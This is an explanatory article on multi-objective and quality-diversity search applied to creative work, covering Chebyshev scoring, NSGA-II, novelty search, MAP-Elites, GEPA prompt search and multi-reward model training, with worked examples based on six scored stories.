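This rule also works with weights: each shortfall is multiplied by the weight on its axis, and the work whose largest product is smallest wins. C wins when the weight on originality is between 4/11 and 7/11, A wins above that range, and B wins below it. Emmerich and Deutz call this score the weighted Chebyshev distance and show that each point on the front, including those in dents, can be reached with some set of weights.

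However, the rule can give a work the same score as one that dominates it. A story with marks of (5, 7) is better than C, but its largest shortfall is also 4. The standard fix is to add a very small multiple of the total shortfall to the largest shortfall. If that multiple is one hundredth, the new story scores 4.06 and C scores 4.08, so the new story ranks ahead of C.

*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) shows how much a planner can lose by using the sum instead. If both methods use the same weights for n objectives, the sum can pick an option whose largest weighted shortfall is up to n times the lowest available. Among the six stories, the sum at equal weights picks A or B, whose shortfall of 7 is 1.75 times C's, fairly close to the limit of 2 for two axes.

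Another way to find C is to set a minimum on one axis and maximise the other. C is the most original story that scores at least 5 for coherence. Raising the minimum step by step traces the front, and Emmerich and Deutz find this easier to control than adjusting weights. But each extra axis needs its own series of minimums, so the number of searches grows exponentially with the number of axes.

### Whether C is a reasonable choice

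Philosophers and economists have argued over whether anyone should choose a work like C. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi imagines two leaders, George and Tony, who disagree about a war. George would most like to stay, then to withdraw in phases, then to leave at once. Tony ranks the options in reverse. Both rate the phased withdrawal closer to their worst option than to their best.

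Levi puts each leader's ratings on a scale from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, and the phased withdrawal gets less than 0.5 from both. Any weighted average of its two ratings is therefore below 0.5, while the better of staying and leaving always averages at least 0.5. Levi holds that a rational choice must be best on at least one permissible way of evaluating the options, so he concludes that the phased withdrawal is forbidden. If the marks for A, B and C are rescaled in the same way, C gets 3/7 for each quality. If the permissible evaluations are the weighted sums of the marks, Levi's rule forbids C too.

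The economist Amartya Sen defends a less demanding rule in *Reason and Justice*, arguing that careful reasoning can end with an option that is not worse than any other, even if it isn't best. Sen's rule allows C because neither A nor B beats it. His earlier article *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) gives formal versions of both rules for choices under uncertain probabilities and notes that they generally differ there too.

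The best argument for Levi's rule compares C with a coin toss between A and B. The toss averages 5.5 on every weighting and C scores 5, so an editor who prefers C to the toss isn't following any weighted sum. But a reader gets only one story, and both A and B are lopsided. Someone who judges a story by its weaker mark has a sensible reason to prefer C, and the rule forbids that preference only because it leaves out this way of judging.

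Levi's rule also has an odd consequence, which he accepts. An editor choosing between only A and C may pick either, but if B is added, the editor may no longer pick C, even though B isn't better than C. Under Sen's rule, a new work can rule out an old one only if it is better.

*Optimization and Beyond* (2024) notes that Levi's rule needs marks whose differences mean something, while Sen's needs only their order. If we replace the marks with their square roots, for example, C passes Levi's test. The article still argues that Sen's rule gives bad advice when a ranking has gaps, because being unbeaten doesn't justify a choice. That is a serious objection to choosing C but not to storing it, because an editor who agrees with Levi can discard it at the end. If the search discards it earlier, an editor who agrees with Sen can't choose it.

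### NSGA-II step by step

Instead of running a separate search for each set of weights, an evolutionary algorithm can improve a whole front at once. NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002, is a standard choice. Each generation has four steps:

1. Make new works by altering or combining current ones. To pick a parent, draw two works at random and take the one with the better rank.
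2. Pool the old and new works and sort them into fronts. The undominated works form the first front. Set them aside, and the works that are now undominated form the second, and so on.
3. Fill the next generation one front at a time until a front doesn't fit.
4. From that front, keep the works with the largest crowding distance, which measures how much empty space surrounds a work's marks.

Suppose the pool contains the six stories plus P (8, 3) and Q (7, 4), which are both rewrites of A. The first front is A, P, Q, C and B, and the second is D, E and F. If the next generation has room for four stories, the algorithm must drop one member of the first front. To choose which one, it finds the gap between each story's two neighbours on each axis and averages the gaps.

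| Story | Marks | Originality gap | Coherence gap | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 2) | – | – | infinite |
| P | (8, 3) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | (7, 4) | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | (2, 9) | – | – | infinite |

Stories at the ends have a neighbour on only one side, so their crowding distance is set to infinity. P has the smallest distance and drops out, while C survives easily. None of these steps required weighting the objectives.

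With room for only two stories, though, the algorithm would keep A and B and lose C, so a small population can have the same problem as the weighted sum. With room for six, it would keep the whole first front and add either E or F at random, since both are at the ends of the second front. The algorithm measures crowding only within a front, so E would count as uncrowded even though A is right next to it and better on both marks.

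Crowding distance also depends only on the marks works receive, not on what kinds of work they are. It can rate two versions of the same horror story as well spread out because their marks differ, and it treats a romance and a western with the same marks as duplicates.

### Hypervolume, decomposition and too many axes

Some algorithms score the set directly by its hypervolume, which is the size of the region of possible marks, measured from a chosen floor, that at least one work in the set equals or beats. SMS-EMOA adds one new work at a time and, when all the works are undominated, removes the one whose loss shrinks that region least. If the set is A, B and C and the floor is (0, 0), removing C shrinks the region by 9 units of area, while removing A or B shrinks it by 8. SMS-EMOA would therefore keep C, which NSGA-II would drop.

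Decomposition methods go back to single scores but use many at once. MOEA/D chooses a range of weightings for the axes and keeps one work for each. It breeds each work with those kept for similar weightings, so a good idea can spread from one compromise to the next. Which works it keeps depends on the scoring rule. With originality weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the largest-shortfall rule keeps B, C and A respectively, while weighted sums would never keep C.

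Sorting by dominance works less well with more axes because the first front grows. With ten random axes, that front holds about 765 of 1,000 works. If NSGA-II has to keep 500 of the 1,000, it removes only 235 by dominance and the other 265 by crowding distance. The search then selects mainly for unusual combinations of marks, whether or not the works are good.

When there are many axes, Emmerich and Deutz say researchers generally prefer decomposition, since each weighted score still ranks all the works. Hypervolume takes too long to compute exactly with that many axes. They also suggest merging axes that rise and fall together, or asking the user for preferences during the search. For an editor with ten axes, cutting the list to three or four is probably the best first step.

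### Training a model on several rewards

Training produces a model that can write many different stories, whereas a search produces the stories themselves. A reward is a score given to an output, and training makes the model produce high-scoring outputs more often. Developers can train on several rewards at once, such as originality and coherence for a language model, or fidelity to the prompt and visual appeal for an image model.

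A front of models differs from a front of works if we judge models by their average marks. A model that writes A half the time and B half the time averages (5.5, 5.5), so it dominates a model that always writes C, although it never writes a balanced story. If training can produce any mixture of outputs, the front of models has no dent where a weighted sum would miss models, but the weighted sum still misses balanced stories like C.

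Applying the shortfall rule to average marks still favors the mixture, which misses the ideal by 3.5 on each axis, while C misses it by 4. The model that writes C wins if we score each story first and then average the scores, because its average largest shortfall is 4 and the mixture's is 7.

According to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn to balance several objectives, most reinforcement learning of this kind uses weighted sums because they are simple. On the benchmark's most strongly dented fronts, a smoothed version of the shortfall rule gave the most reliable results. That rule needs an ideal point, which is unknown when training starts, so the researchers kept updating an estimate. The benchmark doesn't test creative writing, but the rule isn't specific to the benchmark's tasks.

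To get a set of models, developers usually repeat the training with different weights, but evenly spaced weights can produce models that cluster in one part of the front. *SURF* (2026), which lists style control among the criteria that developers balance in language models, adjusts the weights to spread the results evenly. Even with better spacing, a weighted sum can't reach a point in a dent. Other methods look for changes that improve every reward at once. They can reach points that a weighted sum can't, but *SURF* notes that they typically return one model per run and don't let the user specify the trade-off.

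Interpolation produces many models from only two training runs. Developers train one copy of a model for originality and another for coherence, then average the numbers inside the two networks in different proportions, which gives a line of models between the two. In an idealised case, where each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best settings, every model on the line is the winner for some weighted sum. This is not guaranteed for real networks. A blend may be worse than another model on both rewards, or it may lie in a dent in the front, where no weighted sum would select it. Developers therefore have to test the blends and discard the dominated ones.

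Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of outputs in which people have marked the one they prefer. With several objectives, people can mark the more original story and the more coherent story separately. A common approach then trains towards a weighted sum of the scores that these choices imply, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀(y) is the original model's probability of writing story y, s(y) is the weighted score and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

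p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(s(y)/β).

Suppose the original model writes A, B and C equally often and the two objectives have equal weights. The trained model then writes C 23% of the time with β = 1, but only 0.3% of the time with β = 0.1. At every weighting, C is less likely than the better of A and B, so the method favours the part of the front that weighted sums can find. A strong penalty keeps some compromise stories, but only because the original model already wrote them.

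### Prompt search with GEPA

A search can also improve a model's instructions without changing the model. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a pool of prompts. In each round, it picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a few training tasks. A language model reads a record of the run, including any written feedback, and revises the prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger set of test cases and adds it to the pool.

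GEPA treats each test case as a separate objective. To pick a parent, it finds the prompts with the best score on at least one case, removes any that another of them dominates, and draws one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of cases each prompt leads on. *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains that the excluded prompts stay in the pool and that, at the end, the search returns the prompt with the highest average score.

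This rule keeps less than the full Pareto front. If originality and coherence were the only test cases, A and B could be parents but C could not, because it leads on neither. A story with marks of (8, 8) could not be a parent either, although it is undominated and GEPA would return it as the final answer. The problem is smaller with many test cases, especially pass-or-fail ones, because every prompt that passes such a case ties for the lead on it.

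Agrawal and colleagues tested the parent rule by changing only that part of the search. They used the language model Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks covering question answering, instruction following, fact-checking and privacy.

| How the search picks parents | Average score |
|---|---|
| No search, original prompts | 48.8 |
| Always the best prompt so far | 54.9 |
| One of the best four | 54.0 |
| GEPA's rule | 61.3 |

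In one example, the search that always used the best prompt found an improvement early, then used the rest of its budget trying to refine it without success. This is good evidence that keeping different partial successes can help to find a single winner. It is weaker evidence that doing so helps to produce a varied set, because GEPA returns only one prompt.

An explicit archive may do better still. The search system *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) replaces GEPA's rule with a form of MAP-Elites. It matched or beat GEPA on four prompt benchmarks with less than half as many test runs. But LEVI also starts from deliberately varied prompts and scores them on a smaller selection of test cases, so the overall comparison doesn't show how much the archive contributed.

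*CRAFT* (2026) comes closer to searching for a full front of prompts. It uses NSGA-II's selection with task score and prompt length as the objectives, so a prompt can survive without being the highest-scoring or the shortest.

Neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Tanveer tested creative writing. An editor could adapt GEPA by using story briefs as the test cases, so that a prompt that produces the best ghost story can be a parent even if it produces poor comedies. Noise in the judge's scores would matter more than in the original benchmarks, because one lucky score could put a weak prompt in the lead on a brief. Scoring several stories per brief and averaging the results would reduce that risk but require more calls to the judge.

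## Searching for novelty instead of quality

A multi-objective search still selects works for being good in some respect. Novelty search ignores quality and selects works for being unlike the ones it has already found. A round goes like this:

1. Describe every new work as a point. The coordinates can be descriptors or a vector from a neural network.
2. Find the work's k nearest neighbours among the rest of the population and an archive of earlier works. Its average distance from them is its novelty score.
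3. Take the works with the highest scores and alter or combine them to make the next population.
4. Store any work that scores above a fixed threshold in the archive.

If n₁ to nₖ are the neighbours of work x and d is the distance between two works, then

novelty(x) = (d(x, n₁) + d(x, n₂) + … + d(x, nₖ)) / k.

Suppose the share of dialogue is the only descriptor and k is 2. The archive holds one story with 10% dialogue and one with 50%, and the population consists of the four stories in the table.

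| Story | Dialogue | Two nearest neighbours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 12% | 10%, 20% | (2 + 8)/2 = 5 |
| S | 20% | 24%, 12% | (4 + 8)/2 = 6 |
| T | 24% | 20%, 12% | (4 + 12)/2 = 8 |
| U | 80% | 50%, 24% | (30 + 56)/2 = 43 |

U becomes a parent even if the writing is terrible. With a threshold of 20, it is also the only story that enters the archive. If two rewrites of U then have 78% and 83% dialogue, they score only 3.5 and 4 because each is close to U and to the other rewrite. The search therefore soon has to move to stories with different proportions of dialogue.

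Without an archive, the search could move away from stories with little dialogue, keep no record of them, and later treat them as new. *BR-NS* (2021) describes how novelty search can cycle like this when the archive is too small for a space with many dimensions.

### The maze experiments

The best-known evidence for novelty search comes from simulated robots. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved small neural networks that steer a robot through a maze. They compared three ways of selecting networks: by how close the robot finished to the goal, by how far it finished from where other robots had finished, and at random. The closeness score ignored walls. The table shows how many of 40 runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

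| Selection | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of final position | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Random | 21 | 4 |

Novelty also won on speed in the medium maze, where it needed 18,274 trials on average and closeness needed 56,334.

The hard maze has dead ends that lie near the goal in a straight line. A robot that drives into one scores well, while a robot on the real route must first move away from the goal and scores worse, so selection keeps the robots in the dead ends. Researchers call such an objective deceptive because scores along the way favor the wrong robots, even though a robot that reaches the goal gets the best score. Random selection did about as well as selection by closeness, so closeness gave the search no useful guidance in this maze.

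Under novelty search, robots still end up in the dead ends. But once several have finished in one, another robot that finishes there scores almost nothing, while a robot that gets round the next corner scores more.

The result depended much more on what the robots' descriptions captured than on how precise they were. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, 11 of 40 runs succeeded, because robots in very different parts of the maze counted as the same. When they divided the maze into 16 squares and recorded only the final square, the search took about three times as many trials but still reliably found the goal. For stories, a rough descriptor that separates different kinds of plot may be more useful than a precise one that groups them together.

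*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the tests and added harder mazes. Novelty search succeeded in 49 runs on the medium maze and 48 on the hard one, but in only 24 on the hardest.

These mazes suited novelty search because their designers made them deceptive on purpose. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective. They also note that novelty search doesn't reward refining a solution after finding one. The experiments show that a reasonable-looking score can be useless as a guide, though this may not hold for drafts of fiction.

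### Too many ways to be different

Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the hard maze's outer walls. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness solved it in 2. A robot could now finish somewhere new just by driving in a slightly different direction across the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze.

Nearly all possible strings of words are gibberish rather than fiction. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^1,200 strings of 300 words, so novelty search can keep finding new gibberish for as long as it runs. The same problem appeared in the Divergent Association Task, where random nouns scored higher than every language model.

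Novelty search can work even with many dimensions. In another test with the outer walls in place, Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 positions along each robot's route, which gave 400 coordinates, and novelty search did about as well as before. They credit their networks, which start simple and grow, so the search tends to find simple behaviour before chaotic behaviour. A language model partly protects a search in a different way, because it mostly writes readable prose. But it can write very strange prose from the start, so the search can reach strange stories before it has exhausted the sensible ones.

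### Keeping worthless works out

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum standard. In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), Lehman and Stanley let only candidates that meet the minimum become parents, and select among those for novelty. They took the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to survive and reproduce. In two maze tasks, this method reached the goal more consistently than plain novelty search or selection for closeness to the goal.

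A minimum standard works well for game levels. *Evolutionary Level Repair* (2025) explains that players can put up with an ugly level, but a beautiful level that nobody can complete breaks the game. For example, a network trained on levels from the puzzle game Lode Runner produced nice-looking levels, most of which had no solution.

The right minimum is harder to choose for stories. With a minimum of 4 for coherence, A and E could not be parents. A lower minimum lets in more nonsense, while a higher one may exclude a confused draft that two rewrites could have made good. If none of the early works pass, the search has no parents. An editor can avoid this by starting with works that already pass, or by keeping the failures in a separate pool and selecting those that come closer to the minimum.

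A minimum also does nothing to improve works that have passed it. Local competition encourages further improvement by comparing each work's quality only with that of similar works. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) count how many of a candidate's nearest neighbours it beats, and use this count as an objective alongside novelty. Suppose D has a total of 8 and its three nearest neighbours are westerns with totals of 5, 6 and 7. D beats all three, so it scores 3. E has a higher total, 9, but it scores 0 if its neighbours are horror stories with totals of 10, 11 and 12. MAP-Elites also compares only similar works, but groups them into fixed cells.

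In a test of local competition, simulated creatures had to travel as far as possible. Novelty depended on a creature's height, mass and number of moving joints. Selecting for novelty alone produced many kinds of bodies, but none that worked. Selecting for distance alone usually produced a single body plan. Using novelty and distance as two objectives produced the fastest creatures, but a typical run still contained variants of one plan, because a tall, light creature can't keep up with a medium-sized one however good it is for its kind. Local competition produced bodies as varied as those from novelty alone and got the best performance out of each kind. Its fastest creatures were slower than those from the two-objective search, but about as fast as those from selecting for distance alone.

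Someone who mainly wants one good result can therefore reasonably treat novelty as one objective alongside overall quality. According to *Abandoning Objectives*, Jean-Baptiste Mouret found a similar pattern when he repeated the maze experiment in 2009. Searching for novelty alone solved the maze soonest, but searching for both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact solutions.

For creative work, this approach still needs a minimum standard of quality, because the strangest piece is always on the Pareto front, even if it is nonsense like the random nouns. Novelty scores also fall as similar works arrive, so a story can drop off the front even though nobody has written a better one.

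### New compared with what

A novelty score depends on the works used for comparison. People use "novel" to mean at least three things: new to the archive, new to the model's usual output, or new to the world. A ghost story is new to an archive of comedies, although people and language models have written thousands of ghost stories. If a model sets nearly all its stories in a lighthouse, a story about a tax inspector is new for that model but hardly new to the world.

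The same formula can measure all three kinds of novelty, depending on which works are used for comparison. Before the search starts, an editor could fill the archive with 500 of the model's ordinary stories to push the search away from the model's habits, or with published stories to push it away from those. No collection holds everything people have made, so novelty to the world can only be estimated.

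### Images and sounds that are new to the archive

*Evolve to Inspire* (Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn and colleagues, 2025) applies novelty search to pictures with a system called WANDER. A language model rewrites an image prompt, an image generator draws the result, and the new picture replaces the least novel one in a fixed-size pool if it is more novel. WANDER measures novelty by the distances between pictures, which it computes with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. It also gives the language model instructions called emitters, such as "adjust the lighting", so that the rewrites change the prompt in different ways.

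Its competitors included Lluminate, a similar system that Joel Simon describes in *Creative Exploration with Reasoning LLMs* (2025), and QDAIF, which the researchers adapted from text to images. In the table, the Vendi score estimates how many effectively different images a pool contains, and LPIPS is the average perceptual distance between two images.

| Method | Vendi score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
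| QDAIF | 1.80 | 0.51 |
| Lluminate | 3.29 | 0.75 |
| WANDER without emitters | 2.61 | 0.79 |
| WANDER | 3.60 | 0.80 |

The Vendi score is somewhat biased towards WANDER because it uses the same kind of CLIP vectors that the search was designed to spread out. LPIPS is a better check, and by that measure WANDER's images still vary more than QDAIF's, but the emitters barely help. Inch and colleagues report that about one image in 100 strayed from the prompt's subject. They didn't measure how good the images looked or ask anyone to rate them.

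Simon used Lluminate mainly on code that draws animations and clocks, with k set to 3. The most varied populations had much longer code, and some outputs didn't work at all. Simon acknowledges that the system has no minimum standard of quality, and he reports no human ratings.

There is similarly little evidence about whether people value the sounds these searches produce. *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues, 2026) used MAP-Elites to find synthetic sounds that a classifier would confidently place in each of 521 categories. The search filled its archive with varied sounds, but the only evidence of their appeal comes from the researchers' own informal listening.

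### Images that are new to the model's usual output

Asking an image model for "a new type of pet" usually produces a cat or a dog, perhaps with wings. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (Golan, Nitzan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for avoiding such familiar results. As the image forms, a vision-language model identifies what the image shows, such as "cat", and adds it to a growing list of things the generator steers away from for the remaining steps. The method aims directly at novelty in the second sense, but it isn't novelty search because it keeps no archive and doesn't select among finished images.

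The researchers also asked 25 participants to judge how creative the images were and whether each still looked like a pet, a bag or whatever the prompt had asked for, and collected 3,200 responses. Plain requests for something new gave recognisable but ordinary objects. Two earlier methods gave moderately creative objects that were often hard to recognise. The new method did well on both questions. These judgements are better evidence than a distance between vectors, although people may find a bag creative and recognisable without wanting it.

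### Text and music that are new to the world

The closest practical test of whether a text is new to the world is to compare it with the model's training data. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) measures how far a model's output is from the closest passage in that data. Among the small open models it tested, the smaller ones often produced more novel text, and training them to follow instructions increased novelty. This could be consistent with Nakajima and colleagues' suggestion that such training makes answers predictable, because a model can give nearly the same answer every time even if nothing in its training data resembles that answer.

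On its own, distance from existing text is a poor guide to creativity. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) collected 8,618 annotations by expert writers on passages by people and language models. It compared these with n-gram novelty, a measure based on short runs of words that don't occur in a reference collection. The experts were more likely to judge an expression creative if it was more novel, but about 91% of expressions in the top quarter for novelty were not judged creative. In text from open models, but not in human text, more novel expressions also tended to make less sense in context. A search that selected a model's text for n-gram novelty would therefore probably make the text less sensible.

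*LLM Review* (2026) measures how far generated stories are from a collection of science fiction, and similarly warns that greater distance may reflect randomness instead of better writing. It therefore reports quality scores from a language model alongside the distances. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) includes quality in its definition of novelty. This gives more sensible rankings, but a search that uses such a measure is no longer searching for novelty alone.

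*Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) proposes separate measures of value, novelty and surprise for music. Novelty is a piece's distance from a reference collection, and surprise is how far it departs from what a listener expects. A piece can have either without the other. For example, an unfamiliar piece can be predictable from one bar to the next. The paper doesn't test the measures on listeners, but it discusses an earlier study in which 43 listeners judged unfinished pieces. Those listeners rated novelty and surprise almost identically, and value and novelty were enough to predict how creative they found a piece.

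When people call something new, they may not be comparing it with any of these collections. *Estimating Image Creativity* (2026) found that participants judged an image's novelty largely by how rarely they would see such a thing in everyday life. They also considered whether it had a plain background and was a photograph. Models that detected unusual pixel patterns predicted these judgments poorly, while a vision-language model did much better when prompted to consider the same factors. A search could therefore find a picture unlike everything in its archive that people still consider ordinary.

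## Keeping the best work of each kind with MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites builds local competition into the archive, because a new work competes only with the current elite of its own cell. In plain words, the default version that Mouret and Clune give is:

```
make a few starting works and try to place each one as below
repeat until the budget runs out:
    pick a filled cell at random and take its elite as the parent
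    alter the parent to make a new work
    measure the new work's quality score and descriptors
    find the cell that matches the descriptors
    if the cell is empty, or its elite has a lower score:
        store the new work as the cell's elite
    otherwise:
        discard the new work
return all the elites
```

Suppose the cells are the four genres and the quality score is originality plus coherence. The search starts with stories E and B, then makes the other four by rewriting elites.

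| Step | New story | Parent | Genre | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | – | horror | 9 | fills the horror cell |
| 2 | B | – | romance | 11 | fills the romance cell |
| 3 | A | E | horror | 11 | replaces E |
| 4 | C | B | comedy | 10 | fills the comedy cell |
| 5 | D | A | western | 8 | fills the western cell |
| 6 | F | C | romance | 9 | rejected, because B has 11 |

The archive ends up with A, B, C and D. The order of arrival affects which stories become parents. E and F both total 9, but E came early enough to hold a cell and become A's parent, while F arrived after B and left no descendants. Ties also go to the earlier story, because a new one has to score higher to replace it.

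Every filled cell is equally likely to supply the next parent, so D gets a quarter of the rewrites after step 5 despite having the lowest score. A rewrite can also land in a different cell from its parent, as when a rewrite of the romance B became a comedy. In a test on small neural networks, Mouret and Clune found that most elites came from parents in nearby cells, but that family lines often crossed large parts of the archive. They also cite a 2015 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better works for each cell than a separate search for that cell did.

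### Why D survives

C still dominates D, but only another western can take D's cell.

The same rule protects improvements in weak areas. Suppose a rewrite of D scores (5, 4), which C still dominates. Mouret and Clune describe an earlier algorithm, MOLE, that selected for overall quality and for distance from other works. MOLE could lose this rewrite, which neither scores high overall nor differs much from the other westerns. MAP-Elites stores it immediately because it is the best western so far.

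The rule also defines a partial order, in which one story beats another if they share a genre and the first has the higher total. Ties aside, the elites are the stories that no other story beats. This order ranks only two of the fifteen pairs, A over E and B over F, while Pareto dominance ranks three.

Keeping the best work of each kind suits works that people can rank within a kind but not across kinds, which is roughly how Dworkin saw the greatest artists. It is less suitable when works of different kinds are easy to compare. A western with marks of (1, 1) would keep its cell until a better western came along, even though C is clearly a better story. An editor can exclude such weak works by setting a minimum score for entry. This compares all genres on one scale, but only crudely, and even Dworkin thought crude comparisons were possible.

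### The ranking inside each cell

Inside a cell, MAP-Elites still assumes a complete ranking. Suppose a new horror story, G, has marks of (4, 6). Its total is 10 and A's is 11, so the search discards G, even though A is much more original and G much more coherent. If neither story is really better, that choice is arbitrary.

The number of cells determines how much the score affects which works are kept. With a single cell, every new work competes with the best one so far, and the method becomes an ordinary search for a single winner. If every possible work had its own cell, the search would keep everything and the score would have no effect. Splitting horror into ghost stories and slasher stories would save G only if G and A fell into different cells.

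*Multi-Objective Quality Diversity Optimization* (Pierrot, Richard and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption by keeping a Pareto front in every cell. In its method, MOME, a new work enters its cell unless a work already there dominates it, and it removes any works there that it dominates. A and G would both stay. If a horror story with marks of (10, 7) then arrived, it would replace both, so the archive can shrink as well as grow. To choose a parent, MOME picks a filled cell at random and then a random work from that cell, so cells with more works aren't chosen more often.

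For stories, the method needs the usual definition of dominance. Pierrot and colleagues count one work as dominating another only if it is better on every objective, so the repaired version of A from the panel test, with marks of (9, 3), would leave A in place at (9, 2). With whole-number marks, a cell could then fill up with slightly different drafts of one story.

Fronts can still grow long, so MOME caps them and removes works at random when a cell is full. *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025) describes a later version that removes the work with the smallest crowding distance instead, much as NSGA-II does. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) extends the method to archives without fixed cells.

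Pierrot and colleagues tested MOME on two mathematical functions and three simulated robots that had to run fast with little effort. They compared it with NSGA-II, the similar algorithm SPEA2, and ordinary MAP-Elites, which scored candidates by the sum of the objectives. Each method could try a million candidates. On every task, MOME had the largest hypervolume summed over all cells, as expected, since it is designed to increase that total.

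A better test is to ignore the cells and take one front from everything each method found. On this test, MOME was slightly worse than the multi-objective methods on the mathematical functions and not significantly different on the robots. Maintaining fronts in 128 cells therefore reduced overall quality very little. Ordinary MAP-Elites also did well on the robots, but partly because of the objectives' scales. On one robot, speed ranged from 0 to 4,000 while effort varied by only about 4 points, so speed accounted for most of the hypervolume.

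The main burden for an editor is reading. The experiments allowed up to 50 works in each of the 128 cells, or 6,400 in total. Adding objectives leaves even more to read, because dominance then removes fewer works. Two or three objectives and a cap of a few stories per cell are probably enough.

### Centroid cells, adaptive variation and islands

Most variants of MAP-Elites keep the same basic loop and change the cells, the way the search makes new works, or the number of archives.

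The number of centroid cells doesn't grow with the number of axes, which saves memory and preserves competition. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) compared the two kinds of archive on a simulated six-legged robot that had to walk fast. The centroid archive always had 10,000 cells.

| Axes | Cells in the ordinary grid | Best speed with the grid (m/s) | Best speed with centroid cells (m/s) |
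|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

In a huge grid, almost every new gait lands in an empty cell, so the search keeps it however slow it is. The same would happen with stories. If a search spread 2,000 stories evenly over 100,000 cells, only about 20 would land in an occupied cell. With 81 cells, each cell would receive about 25 stories, and its elite would be the best of them.

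The best number of cells depends on the task. When Vassiliades and colleagues raised the number of centroid cells to 100,000, the robot's best speed fell significantly. But in a maze, results kept improving up to 5,000 cells, the most they tried there. Mouret and Clune suggest starting with large cells and splitting them during the run, so the search explores widely first and makes finer distinctions later.

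By default, MAP-Elites makes new works by altering parents at random, regardless of which earlier changes succeeded. Adaptive variation uses those earlier results to guide later changes. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019) combines MAP-Elites with CMA-ES, an optimiser that adjusts the direction and size of its changes based on what has worked. The method only applies to works that a list of numbers can describe, such as the settings of a sound synthesiser, so it can't edit prose directly.

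When a language model makes the changes, the search can train the model as it goes. Chen and Cheng (2026), in *GAE*, point out that MAP-Elites discards a story that scores 10.9 against an elite with 11, just as it discards one that scores 1. Their system uses every score to choose what kind of edit to try and to train the language model that makes the edit. It does well at finding equations for physical systems, but it keeps a fixed-size list of the highest scorers instead of cells, so it is only a partial example of improving MAP-Elites.

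Islands are separate archives that evolve independently and occasionally exchange works. They guard against one early success spreading everywhere. If the first good story is set in a lighthouse, its descendants may soon fill the horror, romance and comedy cells with more lighthouse stories. Other islands can develop different stories in the meantime.

Too much exchange between islands would defeat the purpose of separating them. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) use islands in a system that rewrites computer programs with language models. They tested it on the problem of fitting 32 circles into a square without overlaps while making the sum of their radii as large as possible. Islands did best when they exchanged programs only with their two neighbours in a ring. Letting every island exchange with every other was only slightly better on average than allowing no exchange.

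### Whether variety leads to a better single work

Someone who wants only one story may still keep an archive if it leads to a better story. In Mouret and Clune's neural network test, the best network from MAP-Elites performed better than the best from an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. They think the problem was deceptive, which would favour a varied search, and they describe their data as preliminary.

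Program search allows a cleaner test because a computer can run each program and measure the result without relying on anyone's taste. A language model proposes changes to a program, and the search algorithm selects which version to change next.

The CodeEvolve experiment is the most favourable to MAP-Elites. On the circle problem, Assumpção and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with centroid cells, MAP-Elites with an ordinary grid, and a simple rule that replaces the worst program in the population whenever a better one appears. They report that the search beat the published score of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's closed system, only when it used MAP-Elites, and that centroid cells did best.

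This evidence comes from only one problem, and the full system's best score is only about 0.06% above AlphaEvolve's. Surprisingly, the default axes are the program's score and its running time. When score is an axis, weak programs survive only because they occupy different cells from strong ones, as E did when originality was a descriptor with five bins. The benefit may therefore come from keeping some weaker programs, whether or not they solve the problem differently.

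*Loreley* (Chen, 2026) tested an archive against a stronger competitor, a method that always edits the best version found so far. The task was to speed up Zstandard, a data compression library, and each job produced and tested one edited version of its code. Chen ran three methods seven times each, with 48 jobs per run, for a total of 1,008 jobs. After each run, Chen chose the best version using one set of data and measured its speed on another set that had not been shown to the language models.

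| What the search edits | Average gain in compression speed | Runs that gained at least 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always the original code | 0.50% | 2 of 7 |
| Versions from an archive with a front in each cell | 0.82% | 6 of 7 |
| Always the current champion | 0.96% | 7 of 7 |

The archive's winners were 0.135% slower than the champion method's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.556% slower to 0.161% faster. The experiment shows neither that the archive is better nor that the two methods are equally good. The archive did better than editing the original code, but that difference could also be due to chance.

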